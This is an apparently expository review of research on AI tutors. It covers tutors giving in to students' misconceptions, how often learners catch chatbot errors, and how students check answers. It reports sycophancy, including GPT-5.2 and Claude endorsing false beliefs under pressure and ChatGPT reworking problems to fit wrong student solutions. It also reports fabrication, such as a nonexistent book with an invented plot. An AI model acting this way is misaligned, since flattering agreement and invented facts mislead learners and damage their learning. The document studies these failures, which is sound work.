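Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions, in 2,268 conversations per model. The table shows how often the tutor endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction, with 95% margins of error.

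| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced technical argument | 7.7% (±1.9) | 17.9% (±2.7) |
| Claim of authority | 16.8% (±2.7) | 15.3% (±2.6) |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% (±2.7) | 8.9% (±2.0) |
| All conversations | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models gave in about equally often overall but to different kinds of pressure. GPT-5.2 resisted technical arguments fairly well but pleas badly, and Claude did the reverse. A school that looked only at the overall rates would miss this difference.

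The chatbots gave in to assertive students no more often than to tentative ones. GPT-5.2 gave in to claims of authority at nearly the same rate whether the student was tentative (17.1%) or assertive (16.3%). Claude gave in to technical arguments most often when the student was tentative, in 27.0% of conversations, compared with 14.3% when the student was assertive.

How often the models gave in also varied by subject. GPT-5.2 gave in to 28.6% of pleas in economics, and Claude gave in to 30.2% of technical arguments in chemistry. Within each subject, a few misconceptions accounted for most of the failures. The margins in the table are therefore probably too narrow, because nine conversations about one misconception are not independent tests.

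The tutors sometimes gave in to the misconception and wrote fluent, well-organised explanations supporting it. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that such explanations could make the false belief more persuasive than simple agreement would, but they did not test the effect on students.

The overall rate of 14% depends heavily on who judged the replies. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as judges. Of 4,529 usable replies, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 as sycophantic (under 3%) and Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. The two judges disagreed on 530 replies, so Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed these themselves and ruled that 520 were sycophantic.

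The true rate may be higher than 14% by Kasneci and Kasneci's own standard. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found 10 sycophantic ones that both judges had marked as acceptable. If the replies they checked were typical, the overall rate would be about 23%, with a plausible range of 19–29%. Such disagreements are hard to avoid because a reply that gently corrects a learner and one that politely gives in can use nearly the same words.

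The benchmark also lacks conversations in which the student asks again without pressure. Some tutors might have blurred the correction anyway, so the 14% does not measure how much pressure adds. The differences between kinds of pressure are better evidence that pressure matters. Kasneci and Kasneci did not compare models with and without preference training, so the results cannot show that it caused the failures. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

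### When the student is right

Every student in EduFrameTrap is wrong, so a tutor that rejected everything would get a perfect score, as with the BEA data. Training a chatbot not to give in could make it a worse tutor for students who object because their work is correct. GPT-4 wrongly corrected ten Munich students from 0.3021 euros to 30 cents, and they would have needed a tutor that could withdraw its correction.

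A student's objection is some evidence that the tutor is wrong. Suppose a tutor is right in 90% of the cases where it tells a student that an answer is wrong. Suppose also that students object to 60% of its mistaken corrections but only 20% of its sound ones. After an objection, the probability that the tutor is mistaken is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

In this invented case, the objection raises the chance that the tutor is mistaken from 10% to 25%, so the tutor should check its answer before either giving in or repeating it. A fair test would include students who object when they are right, and would report how often the tutor rejects correct work as well as how often it agrees with wrong answers.

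A student can also have a legitimate reason to cite a teacher. Courses differ in notation and definitions, so a student who says "my teacher counts zero as a natural number" gives the tutor useful information. Softer wording may be sensible too, because harsh correction can discourage some learners and sometimes lowers performance. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and don't count warmth, caution or respect for course conventions as sycophancy. They object only when the tutor endorses a misconception it should correct, or is vague about it.

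One way to keep a tutor's tone from affecting its accuracy is to have other software check the mathematics, as Khanmigo's math agent does. A student's plea does not change the result of a calculation, so the model can rely on that result while wording its reply kindly. This works less well for a misconception in economics, which calculation cannot settle. Such checks also take time, and students and teachers have told Khan Academy that Khanmigo already replied too slowly.

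## How often learners catch errors, and what uncaught errors do to learning

A student can ignore a tutor's error after spotting it, whether the tutor gives a wrong formula or politely agrees with a misconception. Researchers use two rates to describe how well learners spot errors. The detection rate is the share of wrong tutor answers that learners recognise or report as wrong. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that they judge to be wrong. The detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a student who distrusted every answer would catch every error but learn nothing from the tutor.

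In experiments with chatbots, people caught from about 15% to 92% of errors. The low figure comes from people who were busy learning, and the high one from people who had to judge answers one at a time.

### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot tutor for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics being studied. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site similar to an online course. They could use the chatbot as much as they liked, as well as an online textbook or a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

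Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by the university where Li works, reports that participants had, on average, only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

These figures also give a rough idea of how often people acted on what they missed. Suppose the participants who reported an error did as well as the group without errors. Taking the middle of each range, 27.5% and 63%, the other 85% must then have averaged

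(27.5 − 0.15 × 63) / 0.85 = 21%

That is two-thirds fewer right answers than they would have had with an accurate chatbot. Two-thirds is therefore a rough estimate of these participants' chance of acting on an unnoticed error, which is the last factor in the formula for harm.

Li and colleagues call their study quasi-experimental, meaning that random assignment did not control for every difference between participants. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of the errors from the effects of other differences, and concluded that undetected errors harmed both learning and self-efficacy, people's belief that they can succeed at the subject. The practice scores show that the errors got into participants' work, but not whether anyone still believed the false statements a week later.

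Participants who had little experience with chatbots or were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice scores was larger for women and for participants who knew less statistics beforehand. A school that wanted to protect the students most at risk would therefore have to consider both who misses errors and who is harmed most by them, as these may be different students.

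Few participants checked the chatbot's answers, although they had a textbook and a search engine available. Some checked only when a reply conflicted with what they already believed. In Stevens News, Li explains that this may fail for people with "little or incorrect prior knowledge", because they may see no conflict. Others were new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better, and accepted its answers. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a later paper by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), adds mental overload and a preference for short-term gains to the reasons learners miss errors.

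### Students who had to judge each answer

Deutsch and Oca collected GPT-5.1's wrong answers for a survey at Duke University, which produced a very different result. In the survey, 38 engineering students saw two questions on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism, each with a GPT-5.1 solution that gave the chosen option and a brief reason. The students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence. All of them had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects, and they were told not to use AI.

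One solution in each subject was wrong. Of the 38 students, 36 rejected the wrong mechanics solution and 34 rejected the wrong one on electricity and magnetism, a combined detection rate of 92.1%. But 4 students rejected the correct mechanics solution and 12 rejected the correct one on electricity and magnetism, a combined false rejection rate of 21.1%. One passage in the paper states that the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the paper's counts show the opposite.

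The study used only four solutions, and students rejected one of the two correct ones three times as often as the other. A different choice of questions could therefore have changed either rate a lot, however many students had taken part.

The survey also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a rank correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, which suggests that heavy users are too trusting. But the accuracy score counted correct verdicts on all four solutions, and in 16 of the 22 wrong verdicts, students rejected a correct solution. Heavy users may just as well have been too suspicious, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Li's finding that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

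Younger learners also did fairly well at catching errors. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a robot called Pepper to a primary school in Hatfield, England, in 2023. The 77 pupils were in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 11) and took part in groups of up to 20. Pepper read out a question from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum, and each pupil wrote down an answer. Pepper then gave an answer generated by GPT-3.5, and the pupils rated that answer by choosing one of five faces, the middle one meaning "undecided".

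Each group heard 20 answers, half of them with some kind of error. The pupils rejected 332 of 460 wrong answers (72.2%) and 130 of 781 correct ones (16.6%). (These are counts of ratings, so each pupil appears many times.)

The set-up probably helped the pupils. Whenever the robot was wrong, it apologised and read out the correct answer, and a researcher discussed it with the class. They would soon have learned that mistakes were common. They also sat together, so one child's laugh or groan could have influenced the others.

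### Noticing an error without a prompt

Both of these studies in effect told learners that an answer might be wrong and asked them to judge it. No one asks students to do this when they are doing homework, so they have to become suspicious on their own while trying to understand the material or finish the exercise.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) recruited students from a beginners' programming course at the University of Illinois for an earlier study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* The students explained pieces of Python code in plain English, and software marked each explanation right or wrong. The software, which was not an LLM, was about 87% accurate in the course. To produce more errors, the researchers set it to mark every answer to some problems as right and every answer to others as wrong.

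The analysis covered 29 students who were interviewed and 36 who took an online survey. In the interviews, the researchers asked students after each problem whether they thought their own answer was correct. The survey only had a button labelled "I think the autograder may have made a mistake".

| | Interview, with a question each time | Survey, with a report button |
|---|---|---|
| Students noticed that a wrong answer had a "right" mark | 32% | 4% |
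| Students noticed that a right answer had a "wrong" mark | 78% | 53% |
| Median time on feedback after a wrong answer got a "right" mark | 26 seconds | 7 seconds |

The question seems to have made a large difference, but the interview and survey groups also differed in other ways. Students volunteered for one or the other, and those who agreed to talk to a researcher for over an hour may have been more conscientious. The interviewed students also had a person watching them.

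Students also don't report every error they notice. In the survey, 17 of the 36 students admitted that they had not reported every mistake they thought they saw. The 4% therefore understates how often students noticed errors, and the 15% for the statistics tutor may do the same, even though those participants could earn a bonus.

The measured share of people who noticed an error in the statistics tutor may be too low, but the practice scores limit by how much. If everyone who noticed an error then did as well as the group without errors, and everyone who missed one got the problem wrong, the share who noticed would be 27.5/63, or 44%. It could be higher only if many people noticed an error but could not work out the right answer.

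The table also shows that students are much better at noticing when a correct answer is marked wrong than when a wrong answer is marked right. This is partly because many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw they had been marked right. Li, Hsu and colleagues also suspect that students are reluctant to admit a mistake after a program has approved their answer. If chatbot tutors have the same effect, students will usually object when a tutor reports an error that isn't there, but let a missed error pass. The voice tutor in the Scratch lessons missed errors far more often than it invented them, so its most common failure was the kind students are least likely to catch.

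### Knowing the answer already

Learners notice an error most easily when they have another answer to compare it with. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of undergraduates, a student asked ChatGPT for the mean of some scores and got 11. The student, who already had the right number, replied "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and corrected itself.

The Hatfield pupils all wrote down their own answers before the robot spoke, so we can see what happened when those answers were right or wrong.

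| Share of the robot's answers that pupils rejected | Wrong answers | Partly correct answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's own answer was right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 32 of 177 (18%) | 22 of 533 (4%) |
| Pupil's own answer was wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 71 of 120 (59%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Pupils who had solved the problem could tell the robot's wrong answers from its correct ones very well. Those who had not solved it rejected 64% of the wrong answers, but also 44% of the correct ones. Much of their apparent skill probably came from rejecting answers that differed from their own. For example, if the correct answer is 28, a child who has written 24 will object to a robot that answers 26 and also to one that answers 28.

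The same pattern may explain the middle column. Most of GPT-3.5's partly correct answers gave the correct result with a wrong explanation. Pupils who had the right result rejected few of these answers, presumably because the robot's result matched theirs and they did not check the explanation. Helal and colleagues did not ask the pupils how they decided, so this is only a plausible reading.

Being generally good at a subject doesn't always help a student catch errors. In the programming study, students who expected an A were worse than the others at noticing that a wrong answer had been marked right, and their later performance fell further. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that these students were more confident in their wrong answers. The older pupils in Hatfield did not do significantly better than the younger ones, though they had all passed through or beyond the school year the questions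 came from. Catching an error seems to depend on whether the learner knows the answer to that particular question.

Prior knowledge accounts for some of the difference between the statistics tutor results and the Duke survey results. The Duke students judged solutions to basic questions in subjects they had studied, while Li's participants were using the chatbot to learn the material. People who know a topic well enough to reliably catch a tutor's errors often don't need much tutoring in it.

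### Errors that are easy or hard to see

The errors also differed. Both of GPT-5.1's wrong solutions at Duke ended in a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, where the right option was also listed, so a student could get the right answer just by choosing another option. The statistics tutor's errors were false statements about the topic during a conversation, with no alternative shown on the screen.

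Overall, the Hatfield pupils rejected 72% of the answers that were entirely wrong but only 103 of 297 (35%) of those that were partly correct. Learners thus seem less likely to reject a faulty explanation when the result is correct. This is a problem for students who use a tutor to understand a method, because they need the explanation to be right. It also suggests that students would have missed many of the Munich exam's subtler errors, such as the mismatched chi-squared explanations.

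The experiments changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the gap between 15% and 92%. I think being asked to judge an answer and already knowing the correct one probably mattered most, because each made a large difference within a single study. But the volunteers in the first comparison chose their own condition, and the second comparison involved children and a robot.

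### What a rejected answer is worth

Half the solutions in the Duke survey were wrong. A chatbot tutor with that error rate would soon lose its users, so the tutors students actually use are probably wrong less often. That difference should strongly affect how much weight students give their own doubts.

Suppose that a tutor gives 1,000 answers, of which 5%, or 50, are wrong, and that students reject wrong and correct answers at the Duke rates. They reject 92.1% of the 50 wrong answers, which is 46. They also reject 21.1% of the 950 correct ones, which is 200. Of the 246 answers they reject, the share that is in fact wrong is

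46 / (46 + 200) = 19%

About four out of five rejected answers would therefore be correct, even though the same students had caught over nine in ten errors. Correct answers far outnumber wrong ones, so students who reject even a modest share of the correct answers will reject more of those than wrong answers.

| Share of the tutor's answers that are wrong | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
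|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the survey | 81% | 9% |
| 20% | 52% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.1% |

The 5% error rate is only an assumption. Munich's lecturers found errors in 7% of GPT-4's feedback, and at that rate the share of rejected answers that are wrong would rise from 19% to 25%. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a much lower rate of 0.14% (five errors in 3,617 messages). That count is almost certainly too low, but if it were right, fewer than one in a hundred rejected answers would be wrong.

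Real students would probably reject fewer answers than the survey's participants, who knew that they were looking for errors. This would not necessarily change the 19%. In terms of odds,

odds that a rejected answer is wrong = odds before judging × detection rate / false rejection rate

Halving both rates doesn't change their ratio, so the result stays the same. The ratio is 4.4 for the Duke students, about 20 for the Hatfield pupils who had solved the problem, and only 1.5 for those who had not. If a tutor is wrong 5% of the time, 51% of the answers rejected by the pupils who had solved the problem would really be wrong, compared with 7% for those who had not.

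Whether this suspicion helps depends on what students do with the answers they doubt. If they look up every one, they make about five checks for each error they find, which may be worth the effort before an exam. If they instead replace the tutor's answers with their own, they avoid 46 of the tutor's errors but discard 200 correct answers.

### Feedback that was always wrong

Participants in Li's study did far worse when their chatbot made errors. But people in another experiment, presented at the same conference in July 2025, learned from feedback that was never correct.

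In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All worked on 12 mathematics problems covering three learning objectives on an online tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback written by an LLM, with errors in none, half or all of it depending on the group. The fourth received no feedback. For each objective, learners answered the same two questions before and after practising, and their learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

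Learners whose feedback was always right and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly, and both gained significantly more than learners who got no feedback. The researchers report no such gain for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time.

Learners who received always-wrong feedback spent significantly longer on the problems and were significantly more confused than those who received no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising when feedback was wrong, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the errors affected learning. The study's summary contradicts itself about whether learners found the always-wrong feedback more or less useful than the other feedback.

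Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback, and thought harder about the mathematics as a result. Their data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers did not control who noticed an error. Meyer (2025), one of the researchers, is more cautious in *AI and learning*, a piece for a general audience. Meyer says students can still learn if they notice the mistakes by engaging with the feedback, but sees reason to think their motivation falls as the mistakes add up.

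Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite research on worked examples with deliberate mistakes. Students who engage with and correct these mistakes can come to understand a concept better than students who see only correct solutions. However, they know there is a mistake to find, while students using a chatbot are not told when an answer is wrong.

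Other explanations don't require learners to notice errors. One is that marking answers right or wrong may have helped by itself. *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), a study of an earlier ChatGPT, notes that its learning gains include the effect of telling students whether their answers are correct. If the same was true here, even learners with useless explanations would have found out which answers to reconsider, while the group without feedback would not. Another is that a wrong explanation can still contain much that is right. A learner can pick up the method from a worked solution that sets up an equation correctly but makes a mistake in the last line.

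The test may have made gains easier because learners saw the same questions twice and only had to improve on those. That alone can't explain why they beat the group without feedback, which also saw the questions twice, but the gains may not extend to new problems.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two results can be reconciled if errors do harm only when people fail to notice them. Li and colleagues found harm from errors that people did not detect. Steinbach's learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, so at least some of them did notice the errors.

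The rest of the reconciliation is inference. First, constant errors may be easier to detect than occasional ones. Someone who receives wrong feedback on all 12 problems has many chances to become suspicious and can then discount all of it. Li's chatbot gave wrong answers only some of the time, so participants had to judge each reply separately. Learners in Steinbach's half-wrong group also had to sort good feedback from bad, and their lack of a significant gain would fit this explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only about 63 people per group if the groups were equal in size, and the lack of a significant gain in one group does not show that it learned less than another.

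Timing may matter too. Feedback normally comes after an attempt, so learners can compare it with their own work, as the Hatfield pupils could. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a concept before trying the problem has no attempt to compare with the explanation. The studies also measured different outcomes. A false statement about what a problem tests would lower the practice score immediately, while Steinbach's learners took a second test on questions they had already seen, when some of the confusion may have cleared.

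The programming study gives some support to the idea that active thought protects students. When the software marked a right answer wrong, 73% of the interviewed students still got a slightly changed version of the problem right later, close to the 78% for right answers marked correctly. In the survey, the figures were 32% and 77%. Li, Hsu and colleagues think that explaining their reasoning protected the interviewees, whereas some survey students reworded good answers until they were too vague to be correct. The survey had only 19 cases of right answers marked wrong, so the 32% is imprecise, but the difference is large.

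Thinking aloud protected students less when the software marked a wrong answer as correct, and many of these students never realised there was a problem. In the interviews, 28% of them got the later version right, compared with 37% after the software had correctly marked an answer wrong. In the survey, the figures were 10% and 32%.

A better test would give learners the same errors but vary how often they occur and whether the learner has to attempt the problem first, then measure learning on new questions weeks later. Until someone runs that test, Li's result is probably the safer guide to homework with a chatbot, because chatbots are right most of the time and students rarely see enough wrong answers in a row to start doubting the next one.

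## How learners judge an answer and what they do when they doubt it

A student who hasn't solved a problem has no solution of their own to compare with the tutor's answer, so they must judge it by other signs. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University how they recognise a chatbot's hallucinations (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). Of the 96 usable comments in the students' replies, 46% described some kind of checking, and the rest described relying on their impression of the answer.

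Just under half of the comments about impressions concerned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Nearly a fifth concerned answers that were too long, too general, too detailed or off the point. One student distrusted a chatbot that was "using big words to make it seem intelligent". Others grew suspicious when an answer gave no sources, or when the chatbot repeated itself or agreed with everything they said.

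Students most often mentioned citations that were wrong or did not exist, which came up in nearly a quarter of 87 comments about kinds of error. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that this is because such errors are easy to verify, and that students miss flawed reasoning more often. Students can't describe errors they never noticed, and because these shares count comments, a student who wrote more counts for more.

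### How well the signs work

A student has good reason to doubt an answer that conflicts with what they believe only if their belief is correct. Otherwise, they may reject a correct answer, as probably happened in Hatfield. For example, a student who believes that heavy objects fall faster will be surprised by a true explanation and reassured by a false one that fits this belief.

Seeming logical is a weaker sign that an answer is correct, because an explanation can be coherent and still false. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44.2% in complex clinical cases.

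A contradiction inside an answer is a more useful sign, because even someone new to the subject can see a problem when two statements can't both be true. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this sign along with two others. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Contradictions made the participants wary, and the participants also looked for sources. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

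People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself. But the explanations came from real chatbots, and only 3 of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. If that share is typical, a student who looks only for contradictions would miss at least three in four wrong answers.

Explanations in general made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made people somewhat more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Part of that benefit depends on people opening the links, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely did. A real source may also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. In mathematics, a lack of sources means little because a sound derivation doesn't need them.

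The length of an explanation can also mislead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 American adults questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the text, much as a beginner does with a tutor. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in the longer ones, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

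The Khalifa students said almost the opposite, that long answers made them suspicious. They may have been thinking of padded answers that they already knew to be wrong. Final-year engineering students may also be harder to impress than the general public. But Steyvers and colleagues measured people's judgements, while the students described their own from memory, and people don't always know what sways them.

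Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, and people were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer. When the researchers matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, ordinary chatbots often sound just as sure when they are wrong.

Repetition mostly shows that a conversation has stalled. One Khalifa student described a chatbot that offered a fix, then another when the first one failed, and then went back to the first. By then the student already knew the fixes didn't work. Repetition doesn't help students spot a wrong answer that the chatbot states clearly and only once. Noticing that a chatbot agrees with everything is a more useful warning, because the student then knows not to treat its agreement as evidence that they are right.

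### Rephrasing and correcting

When students doubt an answer, it is easiest to type another message. To study what students type, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a university in the north-eastern United States for *From Retrieval to Synthesis*. The histories contain 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

When an answer failed, students often rephrased the question or narrowed it, for example by pasting in a specific error message. This can expose errors that come from a misread question or a missing detail. One student added "if it helps v(0) = 0" to a problem, which supplied a starting value the chatbot would otherwise have had to assume. Rephrasing doesn't help with other errors, and students who ask the same chatbot again may get the same wrong answer.

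Students also told ChatGPT that it was wrong. In a long exchange about a tank in a chemical process, one student wrote "you forgot to include the density" and gave the corrected equation. This kind of correction repairs the conversation, but the student has to find the error some other way first.

The chatbot's reply to a correction is poor evidence of who is right. If it apologises and changes its answer, it may be correcting a real mistake or just agreeing with the student. A Khalifa student noticed that ChatGPT would rework a problem to fit the solution a student proposed, even when that solution was wrong. One student in the chat histories typed "i said its A, so say that". If the chatbot then answered A, it would be following an instruction, which is no evidence that A is correct.

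Some students ask the chatbot how sure it is, or ask it for a source. The stated confidence means little if the model reports high confidence almost regardless of the question. A source is more useful, but only if the student looks it up. Of the Khalifa comments that described checking, 30% involved only the chatbot, through repeated questions, requests for more detail, or questions about its sources or confidence.

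Younger learners may find it harder to openly correct a tutor. The children in the Scratch lessons rarely did so, even though the tutor often missed their mistakes.

### Working it out and running the code

A student who solves the problem independently can catch a wrong result, a faulty step, or correct work that the tutor marked as wrong. This check fails when a misconception leads the student to the same wrong answer the tutor gave. It also requires the student to know how to solve the problem, which is often what they asked the tutor to explain.

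Following the tutor's steps takes less effort and is a weaker test. It can reveal an arithmetic slip or an invalid step. But it is easy to agree with each line while reading it, and a solution that starts from the wrong equation may contain no other mistake. In the dog-daycare problem, a student could check every line after "the four sides add up to 490 feet" and find nothing wrong.

At the start and end of the spring 2026 semester, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues asked students at Boston University how they checked AI answers (*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, 2026). Students could describe more than one method.

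| How students said they checked | Start (100 students) | End (99 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem again themselves | 25 | 30 |
| Followed the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Compared with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Compared with online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Checked little, or only in some cases | 5 | 12 |

Some of these increases may reflect wider use, since the share of students who had never used AI for mechanics fell from a third at the start of the semester to 6% at the end. Language models sorted the replies into categories, and nobody has yet compared their sorting with a human's, so differences of a few students mean little.

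The same survey suggests that fewer students will have their own answer to compare with the AI's. The number who said they tried a problem before turning to AI fell from 45 to 36, while the number who let AI lead them through it step by step rose from 7 to 20.

Programmers can run the code to test it without relying on their own judgement. This exposes crashes and wrong output on the inputs they try, but misses errors on other inputs. For example, a function that correctly finds the median of five numbers may fail on six, when it has to average the middle two. Running the code also can't expose a false explanation of why it works.

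Whether students use this test depends heavily on the task. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, surveyed 211 students at Virginia Tech after each of seven assignments in autumn 2025. Among those who had used an LLM, 87.8% said they ran tests in an algorithms assignment, but only 27.5% did so for a user interface design report. The algorithms assignment required students to write tests, so the high figure may not reflect doubt about the LLM. For the design report, where there was little to run, 56% searched the web.

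Students who don't test an answer tend to discover its errors later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who built an app in teams over eight weeks. Some added AI-written code that seemed to work without checking it, and the errors appeared only when the app ran. By then other code could depend on the faulty part, which made it harder to fix.

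### Comparing chatbots

Asking a second chatbot the same question takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. It exposes errors that only one chatbot makes, such as a random slip, but misses errors when both give the same wrong answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that captures this weakness. Of the pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. Those are the pairs in which a student who compares the two answers will see no conflict.

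Suppose that two chatbots each get 10% of questions wrong. Both are wrong on 5% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 4%. At least one is then wrong on 10 + 10 − 5 = 15% of the questions, and the measure is 4/15, or 27%. Comparing the answers reveals a conflict in the other 73% of those questions. The chatbots agree on 89% of all questions, and when they agree they are wrong 4/89 = 4.5% of the time, less than half the 10% error rate of a single chatbot.

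Now suppose that the two chatbots fail on nearly the same questions, so that they give the same wrong answer on 9%. At least one is wrong on 11%, and a comparison reveals a conflict in only 2 of those 11 cases. An answer on which they agree is wrong 9/98 = 9.2% of the time, so the second opinion has added almost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

How often different models make the same errors varies widely. Models rarely shared stable errors in Tan and colleagues' test, but most errors on Colombian law were shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

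An earlier analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 37 models answered 160 of the more than 12,000 test questions incorrectly. On one of these, all 37 picked the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, since unanimous disagreement with it is also a reason to doubt it. All these models are now old. The tests were also mostly multiple choice, and a student who compares two full explanations may spot differences that a comparison of letters would miss.

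If chatbots become more accurate and their errors become more alike, students will see fewer conflicts between chatbots, and the remaining errors will be harder to find by comparing answers. Some students already put too much weight on agreement. One student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026) treated matching answers from different chatbots as a form of checking.

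### Books, websites and other people

Of the Khalifa comments about checking, 70% were about outside sources, including lecture slides, textbooks and students' own notes. Shoufan and Esmaeil also counted running code as an outside source. Students can use a textbook to find a false fact, a wrong formula or a method that the course doesn't use, and a search to check whether a cited paper exists, but they can't use either to check whether the tutor has misread their work. A beginner may also look up the wrong thing. In the Munich exam, a student who looked up the chi-squared formula would have found that GPT-4's formula was correct, and might not have noticed that the explanation was for a different formula.

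Another person can look at the student's work as well as the answer and ask what the student was trying to do. One of the Karlstad students got a long, useless solution from ChatGPT and then solved the problem with teammates. But classmates may share a misconception, and teachers can correct only the answers that students show them.

In *AI in the Classroom*, Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed seven two-hour sessions at the University of Leicester's medical school between January and March 2024. The 45 participants, nearly all second-year medical students, worked in groups of up to eight on questions about patients. They could use lecture slides, the internet and ChatGPT. Most of those who used ChatGPT chose the GPT-3.5 version. A tutor reviewed all their answers before they could leave.

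The students knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but the researchers rarely saw anyone check its answers against another source. One student had stopped checking because the answers matched the slides "pretty much every time". However, the students used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck, often on questions that the slides did not answer. Matching the slides is weak evidence that it answers those questions correctly.

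ChatGPT gave incomplete answers more often than false ones, but it once wrote that protamine, a drug that counteracts the blood thinner heparin, binds reversibly. This was plausible but wrong, and the error was noticed only because the lecture had covered how the drug works.

The students checked answers mainly by debating them in their groups. Groups that were used to working together usually tried a question themselves before they turned to ChatGPT, if they used it at all, and often argued about its answers. In less sociable groups, one student would read out ChatGPT's answer and the others would write it down. The tutor's review then gave every group another chance to catch errors.

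Knowing that someone would look at their answers may also have made the students less careful. Taylor and colleagues give no count of how often students checked, so "rarely" is an impression, though an informed one because two of the researchers were the students' tutors. Many students also said they used ChatGPT when studying alone, when nobody debates or reviews its answers.

Students don't necessarily check more when they work together. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students through three individual assignments and three stages of a team project. Among responses about checking, running tests fell from 33.2% in individual work to 13.8% in team work, while "I did not verify the outputs" rose from 7.4% to 32.6%. But the share of students who did not use an LLM also rose, from 12.9% to 33.7%, and some of them may have answered that they did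 not verify because they had nothing to verify. One stage of the project also involved no code to test. The decline in checking may therefore be smaller than it appears, or students may have left the checking to a teammate.

### Walking away

Some students respond to a poor answer by dropping the subject. Ammari and colleagues describe one who wanted a recent novel for young adults. ChatGPT recommended "Floodlight", a book that does not exist, and gave a detailed plot and a publication date of January 2022, which was later than the September 2021 knowledge cutoff it had stated elsewhere. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left.

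Ammari and colleagues see exits like this as a quiet loss of trust. The log is equally consistent with a student who believed the answer and went to look for the book.

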